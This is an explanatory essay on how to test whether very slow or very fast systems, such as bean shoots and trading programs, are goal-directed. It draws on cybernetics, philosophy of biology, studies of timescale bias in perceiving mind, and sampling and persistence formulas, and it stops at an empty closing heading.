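# Behavioral tests for goal-directedness in very slow and very fast systems

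## What would count as evidence of a goal

A system is goal-directed when it is organized so that its behavior tends to bring about a particular state and changes as needed to do so. The definition covers a homing torpedo, a bacterium swimming toward sugar and a student walking to class, and it doesn't require the system to be conscious. Biologists, engineers and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about which observable behavior would justify the label. Most people judge by watching, which works badly when a system moves far more slowly or quickly than they do.

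The tip of a young bean shoot sweeps around over hours and winds up a pole if it touches one, but a person standing in the garden sees a plant at rest. A share-trading program may send and cancel orders within thousandths of a second, so a person at the screen sees little more than a running total. Time-lapse film can make the shoot look like an arm groping for a handhold, and a slowed-down replay can make the orders look like a hunt, but these resemblances are weak evidence of a goal. A tester can get better evidence by interfering with the system. Before the test, the tester proposes an end state as a candidate goal, such as contact with a support for the bean or a steady holding for the program. The tester can then move the pole and record whether the shoot's path shifts to meet it, or force a large block of shares on the program and record whether it trades its holding back to the earlier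 level.

### The 1943 classification

The method behind such tests goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The paper grew out of wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as narrowing the gap between a current state and an intended one.

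The three men proposed to study any object through its output and its input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. For the bean, light and touch are inputs and the movement of the tip is an output. For the program, prices and completed trades are inputs and orders are outputs. They deliberately left out internal structure, such as nerves or circuits, so the method applies to both organisms and machines, and at any speed, provided the record is fine enough.

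"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" sorts behavior by a series of yes-or-no divisions, starting with the source of its energy. Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive if the energy comes straight from outside, as with a thrown stone. A bird's soaring is also passive, because the bird only steers energy that stays in the air around it. By this standard, a shoot's growth is active, but its swaying in the wind is passive.

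"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behavior into purposeful and random. Purposeful behavior "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has such a final condition. A roulette wheel does not, because it is designed to behave without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in perfect order, but its movement doesn't tend toward any final condition. The clock is the most useful of these examples for a tester because it shows that behavior can be regular without being goal-directed. The same is true of a program that sells a hundred shares at noon every day, whatever the market does.

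The torpedo also illustrates the next division, which concerns feedback. In negative feedback, the distance from a goal drives action that reduces that distance. (Positive feedback adds to the original signal and corrects nothing.) A machine that steers by the light of a moving lamp uses negative feedback. A machine that cannot sense light may still hit the lamp without feedback if it is aimed in advance. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also classes a snake's strike as behavior without feedback, because the strike is too fast to correct. The paper nonetheless holds that all purposeful behavior may need negative feedback in some sense, because signals from the goal must direct the behavior at some time, even if not during the movement.

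Feedback can also make a system miss its goal. If a light-seeking machine overshoots, the stronger error signal turns it back harder, it overshoots again, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth. The water spills, even though the patient is clearly trying to drink it.

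Behavior with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows a moving source but shows no sign of anticipating its path, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires higher-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

The weak point in the definition of purposeful behavior in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is the phrase "may be interpreted". The paper concedes that the definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept because it is useful. It bases the concept on voluntary action. A person who picks up a glass, for example, chooses the purpose, and the muscles follow. This doesn't help an observer decide whether a bean shoot has a goal. The paper becomes more precise only when it narrows the subject to behavior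 controlled by its distance from a goal, and even then an observer must say which final state counts as the goal. Later writers improved on this by asking for patterns that an observer can record.

### Persistence, equifinality and compensation

Persistence is the tendency to move back toward the candidate goal after being pushed off course, more often than would happen by chance. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a student who stops to greet a friend on her way to class and then heads for the lecture hall again. The comparison with chance is necessary because someone wandering at random will also sometimes walk toward the hall.

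Equifinality means reaching the same end from different starting points or by different routes. For example, a student can reach the lecture hall from the dining hall or from her dormitory. The term comes down through Von Bertalanffy's *General System Theory* (1968), which takes its main example from embryos. A normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, from half of a divided egg, or from two eggs fused together. The biologist Hans Driesch had concluded that only a soul-like factor with foresight of the finished animal could produce this result. Von Bertalanffy replied that any open system, meaning one that exchanges matter with its surroundings, must show equifinality if it reaches a steady state. His reply removes the need for a soul-like factor, but it also makes equifinality weaker evidence of a goal, since many things reach steady states. Philosophers usually speak of "plasticity"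 instead, sometimes meaning only that the same end is reached from different starting points. R. B. Braithwaite made plasticity his criterion of goal-directedness in 1953.

Compensation is a change in the system's own activity that cancels the effect of a disturbance. A disturbance is an outside change that would move the system away from the candidate goal if the system did nothing. For example, when the air turns cold, shivering muscles produce heat and body temperature stays near 37°C. Temperature is the controlled variable here, the quantity that the system's actions hold near a particular value. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives another example. Drinking or sweating shifts the concentration of water in a mammal's blood. The kidneys then change how fast they remove water, and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the concentration is again near 90%.

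Compensation and persistence are easy to confuse, and *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) includes compensation in its definition of persistence. It is useful to record where the system ends up (persistence) separately from what it did to get there (compensation). If one gust blows the bean shoot away from the pole and the next blows it back, the shoot has returned without compensating for anything.

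*Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018), a chapter the marine biologist E. S. Russell first published in 1945, contains some of the best examples. A wound closes partly because the tissue beneath it contracts and partly because skin cells spread over the surface. When experimenters blocked either process, the other sped up and the wound closed on the same schedule. Russell also noticed that goal-directed activity normally stops once the goal is reached, even if something else has supplied it. A beetle struggling on its back stops when an experimenter gives it an object to cling to. Testers can use this to distinguish goal-directed activity from activity that runs for a fixed time, which would continue.

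The three criteria come from the same line of philosophical work. Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to modify its behavior with respect to its target, and Ernest Nagel later named persistence and plasticity as the two characteristic properties of such systems. Both men, like most of their successors, treated goal-directedness as something a system either has or lacks. Lee and McShea quantified persistence and plasticity and found that the two vary by degree and partly independently of each other. They set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed, so high scores alone do not settle whether it is. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would also score high on both.

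### Function, intention and design

A tester can misread even a clear result by confusing a goal with a related concept. The closest is biological function, the benefit for which natural selection has favored a trait. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that swim up and down each day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that the movement keeps the light around them roughly constant, so constant light is the goal. Wright took the function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something else that varies with light, such as escape from predators. This disagreement doesn't affect the lamp result, because moving the lamp shows only what the swimming holds steady. Testers need evolutionary evidence to learn why natural selection favored the swimming. Some traits, such as a stag's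 antlers, have a function but no goal.

Conscious intention is a separate question from goal-directedness. Nagel rejected the view that goal-directedness requires an agent with a goal in mind, because that view could not account for a tadpole developing into a frog. Biologists still disagree about the terminology. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, an essay of July 2026, the philosopher James DiFrisco objects that "agency" brings in intentions and deliberation from talk about people. The biologist Sonia Sultan answers that the agency she studies in organisms expresses neither conscious desire nor intention. A test of persistence does not depend on which of them is right about the word.

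Usefulness to a designer can be ruled out as a criterion for a similar reason. Tugby points out that a system that came about by accident could still be goal-directed, and that a weapon could home in on innocent people against its designer's wishes. The designer's intention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. The owner of the trading program wants to make money, but the program's behavior may be organized around something much narrower, such as holding no shares overnight, and may remain so even while the owner loses money.

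### Watching from outside and looking inside

The evidence discussed so far is behavioral, but a rival tradition looks for goals in a system's internal organization. The distinction is not always clear. Lee and McShea class the 1943 paper as an internal account because it explains purpose by a feedback mechanism, while Tugby describes it as an analysis of behavior patterns. Both readings have some merit. Feedback depends on how a system is connected, but an outside observer can look for it by blocking the signal from the goal and seeing whether the behavior is still directed at the goal.

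Okasha argues that goal-directed processes form a real category only if they share something internal, most plausibly an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behavior. He reasons that actual behavior is usually compatible with several goals, and that humans have a well-documented bias toward seeing purpose where there is none. Nagel had defended an external account, arguing that because nobody can observe a program inside an organism, judgments about goals must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. His reply is a good one, and it is compatible with behavioral tests, since a test only has to supply evidence of goal-directedness, not define it.

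The same distinction helps with systems that fail. A definition based on success would exclude a machine that always overshoots its target, so philosophers have tried to repair the definition by asking what the system would do in other circumstances. Tugby argues that the most obvious such definitions face counterexamples or become empty. A tester does not need a full definition and can create some of those circumstances by moving the target or blocking the route.

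Researchers can often inspect the internals of artificial systems, but Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems with both behavioral and internal evidence. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so random wandering matches a perfect search for cheese. Probes of a model's internal states have a different problem, because they learn from examples that somebody has already labeled as goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how anyone could distinguish wanting this piece of cheese from wanting any cheese, or from merely wanting to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The empty maze seems the lesser problem, since a tester can add cheese and then move it. The question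 of how specifically to describe a goal is harder, and experiments can narrow the range of possible goals without ever reducing it to one. Researchers can also use behavioral and internal evidence together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines controlled changes to an agent's environment with probes of its internal representations.

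### Timescale

None of these accounts uses speed to decide whether a system has a goal, but speed affects whether anyone can see the evidence. A system's response time, τ, is the time it needs to undo about 63% of a sudden disturbance. This percentage comes from the simplest kind of recovery, in which the rate of correction is proportional to the remaining error. An initial error x₀ then shrinks to x₀e^(−t/τ) after time t, so about 37% of it is left after one response time and about 5% after three.

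Timescale here means the ratio of the system's response time to the observer's, which is the time the observer needs to register a change. Suppose, for illustration, that a person needs one second, the bean shoot two hours and the trading program one millisecond. The ratio is then 7,200 for the shoot and 0.001 for the program. The person stops watching the shoot before its recovery is well under way, while the program is disturbed and recovers before the person notices either event. In both cases, the quantity being observed can appear to stay constant, as it would if nothing had disturbed it.

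Changing the observer changes the ratio but not τ. A camera that takes a picture every few minutes can follow the shoot, and a log with microsecond time stamps can follow the program. Observers have long needed such instruments. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted in 1943 that machines readily used frequencies of a million per second, while the fastest nerve fibers carried about a thousand impulses per second. Playing the film of the shoot 7,200 times faster brings the ratio to one for a human viewer. But people readily see purpose in anything that moves at a familiar pace, so the argument should rest on the recorded positions rather than the film.

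### The order of the test

The tester first writes down a candidate goal, then chooses observations detailed enough to show how the system reaches it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* describes how laboratory equipment can miss this detail. An automatic recorder counts an animal's lever presses but does not record that the animal used different paws and different approaches, which is the evidence for equifinality.

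The tester next measures the undisturbed system to get a first picture of how it moves, how much it varies and how quickly it changes. The tester can then disturb it at a suitable speed and watch for compensation. The tester learns little from a push that ends long before a plant shoot can respond, or from hourly readings of a program that recovers in milliseconds. The last step is to rule out other explanations, such as chance drift, a fixed schedule like a clock's, or passive settling, in which physical forces alone bring a thing to rest.

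The tester names the goal last, because the results may fit several other goals as well as the one proposed at the start. A shoot that bends toward a pole might be tracking the pole's shade, and a program that sells after a forced purchase might be limiting its losses instead of restoring its holding. To tell such goals apart, the tester has to create a situation in which they would lead to different behavior, for instance by casting a shadow where there is no pole.

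## Choosing what to observe, how often and for how long

People tend to see more mind in things that move at about their own speed. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) tested this tendency in four studies. The studies asked about minds, intentions and intelligence rather than goal-directedness. But judging by eye whether a shoot is reaching for a pole relies on the same sort of impression, so the bias is a good reason to work from recorded measurements.

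### How speed affects what people see

In Study 1, 240 people rated a total of 22 targets, including humans, sloths, hummingbirds, vines and rocks, on how fast they move and how much they appear to have a mind. Targets whose speed was further from human speed tended to get lower mind ratings, with correlations of −0.50, −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups of participants. Some of this is unsurprising, since most people already believe that rocks and sunflowers have no minds. But distance from human speed still predicted the ratings among nonhuman animals alone, while brain weight did not.

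Study 2 reduced the influence of existing beliefs by using unfamiliar targets. Sixty-three students watched films of robots, animated shapes and toy figures at normal speed, slowed to 0.07–0.45 times that speed, or sped up to 2.5–8 times. They attributed the most mind to the targets at normal speed and the least in the fastest films. Changing a film's speed also changes its length and how smoothly things move, so Study 3 used real pedestrians who walked slowly, normally or fast. Students rated those who walked at normal speed as the most intelligent and competent.

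Study 4 is the most useful for a tester. Ninety-four students watched an animated purple blob ooze down a street and eat a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The people in the background moved at the blob's pace, at a third of it, or at 3.3 times it. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when the people matched its pace. The effect was small, about 4% of the variation in ratings, but the blob's behavior cannot explain it, because the blob moved identically in every version.

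*Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) offers a different explanation for the results with human walkers. Viewers may simply like people who walk at a normal speed and credit them with good qualities of every kind. If viewers saw more mind in normal walkers, they should also rate them higher on unpleasant mental traits, such as being scheming or deceptive. The 96 students in the study rated them lower on these traits. On a seven-point scale, normal walkers scored 3.92 for negative traits, against 4.21 for slow walkers and 4.46 for fast ones. For positive traits, normal walkers scored 4.59, slow walkers 4.24 and fast walkers 4.12. The students' general feeling about each walker accounted for part of both patterns. The study tested only human targets, so liking may not explain the results for robots and blobs.

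The effect may also depend on extreme speeds. In *Attributing Mind to Others* (2011), an undergraduate thesis by Zhuzha, 64 students rated people who walked at 3.92, 4.66 or 5.72 km/h, all within the normal range. The average mind ratings were nearly identical, at 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14. The slow and fast walkers in the 2007 study moved at about 2 and 7.5 km/h, speeds that pedestrians rarely choose. Zhuzha also removed the other pedestrians from the films, so either the milder speeds or the lack of other walkers for comparison could have made the effect disappear.

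Speed is one of several cues people use to judge whether movement is intentional. In *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*, Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020) showed students stick figures that bounced around at random, acted together (by chasing or dancing, for example), or seemed to trick and tease each other. They scored each student's description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the figures. Raising the frame rate from about 10 to 26 per second, which made the figures appear to move faster, cut the score for random bouncing from 1.48 to 0.54. It cut the score for joint action only from 2.40 to 2.14, and had no clear effect on the score for tricking and teasing. The pattern of movement therefore mattered more than its speed. But even random bouncing scored 1.48 at the slower speed, and a score of 1 already means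 that a figure acts with a purpose. People can therefore see purpose in aimless movement when the figures look human and move at a comfortable pace.

These experiments tested speeds far less extreme than the ones that matter here. The slowest film in Study 2 ran at about a fourteenth of normal speed, whereas the bean shoot in the earlier illustration responds 7,200 times more slowly than the person watching it. People probably judge badly at such extremes, but the studies don't measure how badly.

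### Time-lapse film and slow motion

Time-lapse photography corrects the mistaken impression that a plant's shoot does nothing. Indiana University's *Time-Lapse Movies of Plant Life* explains that the technique makes a plant's constant motion visible by compressing long periods into short films. Viewers can then notice details worth measuring, such as a change of direction near the pole.

The same film can also make a plant falsely appear to be striving. Morewedge and colleagues remarked that time-lapse might make plants seem to grow toward sunlight because they desire it. Many people in early audiences took the first time-lapse films of plants as proof that plants had souls. According to *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (Parovel, 2023), certain patterns of motion trigger a quick and automatic impression of life and intention, even when the moving things are plain geometric shapes. The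 choice of playback speed therefore affects how purposeful the plant looks.

Researchers have studied this problem more closely with slow motion, which is how a person would watch a very fast system. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) used surveillance footage of a murder and replays of violent contact in professional football. Viewers of the slow version judged the act more intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed. In a simulation of 1,000 juries described in Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*, 39 unanimously found an intent to kill after regular-speed footage and 150 after slow motion. Showing people both speeds reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

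Evidence from football referees is mixed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that slow motion pushed referees toward more severe punishments. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* (Mather and Breivik, 2020) reports that 80 elite English officials who were shown 60 incidents called 54% of them deliberate in slow motion and 56% at real speed, a difference that could easily be chance. Slow motion did sharpen the distinction between red-card offenses, which looked worse, and yellow-card offenses, which looked milder. Expertise may protect people from the bias, or the bias may be weaker than the earlier experiments suggested. Nobody has comparable expertise in watching slowed-down trading orders, so testers can't assume they are immune.

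Film is still useful if the tester takes measurements from it. The tester can print the real time on every frame, since *Time and video speed perception* notes that it is unclear whether viewers work out an event's original duration from a clip's length and speed. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test can then mark the shoot's position in each frame. The tester also needs a comparison. BBC Science Focus's *Plants* describes an experiment in which researchers filmed 20 potted French beans, some alone and some with a garden cane 30 cm away. A sweep toward the cane is weak evidence of goal-directedness if the plants without a cane make the same sweep.

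### Where the system ends

Before recording anything, the tester has to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings, partly because a disturbance has to come from outside the system and compensation from inside it. Suppose a gardener ties a fallen bean shoot back to its pole every weekend. With the gardener's help the shoot reliably returns to the pole, but it may not do so alone. A tester who films it once a week and never sees the gardener will wrongly conclude that the plant returns by itself.

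Often several boundaries are reasonable. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of the person or as an object in the person's surroundings. Software offers even more choices. A learning program's boundary can include its random number generator and whole neural network, or only the network's last few layers. Moving the boundary can change important quantities, including which strategy counts as best for the program.

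For the trading program, the tester could set the system's boundary around the code alone, the code and the exchange's automatic safeguards, or the whole trading desk. Suppose the tester adds 10,000 shares to the program's holding, and the holding is back to normal by evening. The code compensated if the program sold the extra shares, but only the desk as a whole did if a risk manager sold them by hand. The tester should choose the boundary that fits the question, write it down before the test and record everything that crosses it. If a second boundary is equally reasonable, it is better to analyze the data both ways than to argue about which one is correct.

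A tester can easily leave out parts of a system that act too slowly or too quickly for the log to capture. If a program makes thousands of corrections a day and a manager steps in once a day, a one-minute log will probably miss the manager. A log with one entry per day hides the program's corrections and may make it seem that the manager alone controls the system. Before settling on a boundary, the tester can check for omissions by listing everything that can act on the system, with a rough guess at how quickly each acts.

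### What to record and what to count as success

The tester next picks a variable to measure. For the bean this might be the distance between the tip and the pole, and for the program the number of shares it holds. A disturbance must be able to shift the variable, and the tester must be able to measure it precisely enough to notice the shift. For example, a camera that locates the tip only to within 5 cm is too imprecise for studying a 3 cm push.

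Recording one variable is rarely enough, because a well-controlled quantity barely moves and its record looks the same as that of a quantity nobody disturbed. The tester also needs to record the disturbance and any activity that might be canceling it. For a warm-blooded animal in a cold room, that means logging room temperature and shivering as well as body temperature. For the program, it means logging the forced purchase and every order, because the holding alone cannot show who sold the shares. Summaries such as daily profit are poor substitutes because they mix the program's actions with price changes, and two very different days can produce the same total.

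Once the tester has chosen a boundary and a variable, they can turn a rough idea of the goal into a claim that the data could contradict. For example, the vague claim "The program wants a steady holding" could become "After a forced purchase of 10,000 shares, the program's own orders will bring its holding back to within 100 shares of the earlier level in a tenth of a second." The second version includes a target, a tolerance and a deadline, and specifies that the program's own orders must restore the holding.

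Such strictness is needed because anyone can invent a goal afterward to fit whatever happened. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat, stuck on 20°, can pass for a device with the goal of setting the room to 20°, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite a result from inverse reinforcement learning, a field that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behavior, since it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Observation alone therefore cannot identify a goal, which is one reason to disturb the system. If the tester opens a window on a cold day and the thermostat's output doesn't change, the tester can tell that it is stuck.

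### How often to take a reading

The sampling interval is the time between one recorded observation and the next, and the system's response time, τ, determines how long it can be. In the simplest kind of recovery, the error that remains at time t is, as before,

x(t) = x₀ · e^(−t/τ)

so the share of the disturbance that the system has undone by then is 1 − e^(−t/τ).

A slow system with a response time of 60 days undoes only 11% of a disturbance in the first week (t/τ = 7/60). A person who watches for only that week could easily conclude that nothing is happening. After 180 days, or three response times, the system has undone 95% of the disturbance and looks strongly self-correcting.

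If a system has a response time of 20 milliseconds, a log kept once a second will usually miss its whole response to a disturbance. The system undoes 95% of the disturbance in 60 milliseconds, so the chance that a reading falls within that window is 6%. Such a reading would be a single odd number in a flat series, because no measurable trace of the disturbance would be left by the next reading, 50 response times later. The tester might well discard the odd number as an error.

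A workable rule is to take at least five readings per response time. For the fast system this means one every 4 milliseconds, and the readings would be 82%, 67%, 55%, 45% and 37% of the original error, which is enough to see the shape of the curve. For the slow system it means one every 12 days. Hourly readings would add well over a thousand numbers per response time but little new information about the recovery, although they might help average out measurement errors.

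The shape is worth seeing because many systems don't follow the simple formula. A system may wait before it responds, overshoot the goal and swing back, or recover only halfway and stay there. Sparse readings can make these responses look alike. The interval between readings also changes the measured persistence, because frequent readings of a system that zigzags toward its goal show more wrong turns than sparse readings do.

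Badly spaced readings can hide movement or show movement that never took place. Suppose the tip of a bean shoot completes a circle every two hours. A camera that takes one picture every two hours catches the tip at the same point each time, so the shoot seems not to move. With one picture every 110 minutes, each frame shows the tip slightly short of a full circle, so it appears to creep backward and to need 22 hours for one turn. The same effect makes wagon wheels seem to turn the wrong way on film. The tester can check for it by repeating part of the recording with a much shorter interval.

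All of this assumes that the tester knows τ, which is usually what the tester is trying to find out. In a pilot test, the tester can disturb the system once and take readings at widening intervals, for example after 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 seconds and so on up to days or months. These few readings cover a huge range of speeds and show roughly when the system recovers. The tester can then repeat the disturbance and take evenly spaced readings around that time.

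### How long to continue

A record has to be long enough to show a complete recovery, and three response times is a sensible minimum. Shorter records give poor estimates of the response time even when the readings are good. Suppose the slow system starts with an error of 100 units and the tester's instrument is accurate to within 3 units. After a week the true error is 89, so the instrument might read anywhere from 86 to 92, and the formula gives a response time between 46 and 84 days. A reading after 60 days narrows that range to between 55 and 65 days. A week is also too short to tell whether the system will recover fully or stop halfway.

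The deadline in the candidate goal follows from the same formula. The system needs a time of τ · ln(x₀/a) to shrink an error from x₀ to a tolerance a. A program with a 20-millisecond response time and 10,000 unwanted shares needs 92 milliseconds to get within 100 shares of its target, so a deadline of a tenth of a second was fair. With a deadline of 50 milliseconds, the test would have failed a program that was working as the candidate goal described.

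One complete recovery is only one piece of evidence. If a system with no goal is equally likely to end up nearer to the candidate goal or farther from it, three returns out of three will happen by luck one time in eight, and ten out of ten about one time in a thousand. The number of separate recoveries therefore matters more than clock time. If the tester allows three response times for each recovery, ten recoveries take 0.6 seconds for the fast system and 1,800 days, or almost five years, for the slow one.

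The same is true if the tester only watches the system respond to small everyday disturbances. Readings taken close together are nearly identical because the system hasn't had time to move. For a system that follows the simple formula, a long record of length T estimates an average about as precisely as T/(2τ) independent readings would. That is about 1,500 readings for one minute of the fast system, but only about three for a year of the slow one, even if the tester reads the instrument ten thousand times.

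The system may change during those five years. A bean plant grows, flowers and dies within a season. Programmers update a trading program, and its competitors change what they do. By the tenth recovery, the system may have a different response time or a different goal, so an average over all ten might not describe the system at any one time. To check for this, the tester can estimate τ separately from the early and late recoveries and keep a list of known changes, such as software updates. If the estimates differ by more than measurement error can explain, the tester should report them separately.

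Studying several copies of a slow system at once can save time. Ten similar plants, each disturbed once, provide ten recoveries in the time of one. These count as ten independent observations only if nothing else affects all the plants together, as a heat wave in a shared greenhouse would. With a fast system, a tester can collect 1,500 independent readings of the program within a minute, but they all come from the same market conditions. It is better to spread the readings over different days and conditions.

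Daily cycles need similar care. Bianchi, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Dynamics With and Without a Nervous System*, describe how living things synchronize much of their metabolism and behavior to a cycle of about 24 hours. If a tester pushes a shoot aside every morning and finds it back in place every evening, the shoot may have recovered, or it may have made a movement that it makes every day. Varying the time of the push and filming an undisturbed plant alongside would separate the two. (Repeated and rhythmic disturbances can also serve as tests in their own right.)

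### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Another tester could draw a different boundary, track a different variable and reach a different verdict about the same system. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition of agency, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behavior to pursue it. They argue that an observer must make some choice before judging each of these conditions, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

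A system's boundary depends on the frame, as Bohr's stick suggests. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes, and one reasonable list of causes can reveal an agent where another does not. A goal depends on the frame because any behavior fits some goal, so the observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to separate meaningful goals from silly ones. Adaptation also depends on the frame, since a program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change. Because agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of it is relative to a frame.

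The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. Its weakest step is the claim that the choices are arbitrary, because some choices are clearly better than others for a given purpose. For example, a boundary that leaves out the gardener leads to a false prediction about what the shoot will do when the gardener goes on vacation. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a principle for choosing frames, but they leave the question open.

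Even if measurements of goal-directedness are relative to the tester's choices, they aren't necessarily subjective. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who agree to measure it from the platform will get the same number. Likewise, two testers who agree on the boundary, the variable, the candidate goal and the sampling interval can check each other's results. This conclusion is milder than Rajcic and Søgaard's, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and it is easier to work with. To make such checks possible, testers should publish their choices along with their results.

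Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, went further by building the observer into the definition. Their observer only receives a series of observations and keeps some memory of them. An apparent action occurs when the observer makes the same observation twice, with its memory in the same state, and a different observation follows each time. Nothing the observer knows explains the difference, so it suspects a hidden mechanism. The amount of apparent action is the observer's remaining uncertainty about the next observation, S′, given the current observation, S, and its memory, M. In information theory this is written H(S′|S, M).

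They define apparent goal-directedness as the amount by which a standard compression program can shorten the record, on the theory that directed behavior leaves patterns, which make data compressible. To look like an agent, a system has to show both apparent action and apparent goal-directedness. A speck of dust jostled by water molecules shows plenty of apparent action but almost no pattern. A thrown ball follows a very regular path, but an observer who remembers its previous position can predict the next one, so it shows no apparent action. A thief guessing a safe's combination passes both tests, because each attempt starts from the same position but continues differently, and the thief never repeats a combination.

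This definition is too generous as a test for goals. Outdoor temperature would also pass, because it is partly unpredictable and follows strong daily and yearly patterns. The definition includes no candidate goal and no disturbance, and by design it excludes the causes of the behavior. It is useful because it shows exactly how an observer's limits affect the result. To an observer with no memory, a pendulum looks the same each time it passes the center, but sometimes it goes left next and sometimes right, which counts as apparent action. Its motion is also highly regular, so it qualifies as an agent. An observer who remembers just one earlier position knows which way the pendulum is going, so the apparent action disappears.

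The sampling interval can change the verdict in the other direction. In a log with one entry per second, the holding of the trading program with a 20-millisecond response time is constant and therefore predictable, so the program appears not to act. A log with an entry every 4 milliseconds shows the holding jump and return, by amounts that the earlier entries don't predict. A statement that the program "showed no sign of a goal" is therefore incomplete without the sampling interval.

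## Measuring persistence and equifinality in recorded behavior

A tester can use Lee and McShea's two measures to score a record of positions and times. One measures persistence, and the other measures equifinality from different starting points, which they call plasticity. Positions can also be values on a scale, such as the temperature of a house in degrees or a trading program's holding in shares, so a tester can score both in the same way as a bacterium swimming toward food.

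### Persistence

To measure persistence, the tester compares each reading with the one before it and counts a move as good if it brought the system closer to the candidate goal. If G of the N moves are good, the share of good moves is G/N. But a system that wanders at random also makes some good moves, so the tester has to subtract the chance rate, R:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

The numerator is the share of good moves minus the share expected by chance, and the denominator is the largest value this difference could take. A system that makes only good moves therefore scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0.

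If the system can only move toward the goal or away from it, R is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to P = 2G/N − 1. Suppose a trading program changes its holding 40 times, and 30 of them bring it closer to the target. G/N is 0.75, so P is 0.5. The count stops when the program reaches its target, because every move from there leads away. If the program keeps returning to the target all day, the tester can leave out the moves that start within the tolerance.

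The formula for P has no term for disturbances. Lee and McShea reason that a push only moves the system to a new point, and that what matters is its tendency to head for the goal from there. A tester can therefore calculate P from an undisturbed record, but only if the system behaves the same way after a push as before it. For example, a program that sells only when it holds 1,000 shares too many would score poorly on a quiet day and well after a forced purchase.

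Researchers who study random walks use "persistence" to mean the tendency to keep moving in the same direction. A bacterium that swims in a straight line away from its food is very persistent in that sense but not at all persistent in the sense used here.

### How an edge changes the chance rate

In two dimensions, the chance rate depends on where the system is. For example, a beetle on a tiled floor moves one tile at a time, forward, back, left or right, and the tester measures its straight-line distance from a grain of sugar somewhere in the middle of the floor. The table gives R for five positions, and the value of P if half of the beetle's moves from each position are good.

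| Beetle's position | Possible moves | Moves that bring it closer | R | P if half its moves are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, same row as the sugar | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Open floor, different row and column | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Against a wall, directly opposite the sugar | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Against a wall, elsewhere | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.50 |
| In a corner | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Undefined |

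A wall raises R by blocking moves away from the sugar. In a corner, every possible move is good, so we learn nothing from the beetle's choice and the formula divides by zero.

A tester who ignores the walls can find persistence where there is none. Suppose the beetle makes 30 moves on the open floor, 15 of them good, and 30 along a wall, 20 of them good. If the tester sets R at 0.5 for every move, the 35 good moves out of 60 give a P of 0.17. But if the beetle was always in a different row and column from the sugar, the average chance rate is (30 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.67)/60, or 0.58. This equals the share of good moves, so P is 0.

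Conditions other than walls can also vary by location. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person searching a field for a pizza that he can smell only within 10 meters. A single score for the whole field would mix aimless wandering with directed search, so they recommend dividing the field into rings around the pizza and scoring each separately. A boundary can also change how a system moves. Grognot and Taute (2021), in *A multiscale 3D chemotaxis assay reveals bacterial navigation mechanisms*, found that bacteria progressed toward a chemical much more slowly near the top and bottom of their chamber, where the surface bends their paths. Scoring those regions separately would reveal this effect, which correcting R would not remove.

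### Equifinality from different starting points

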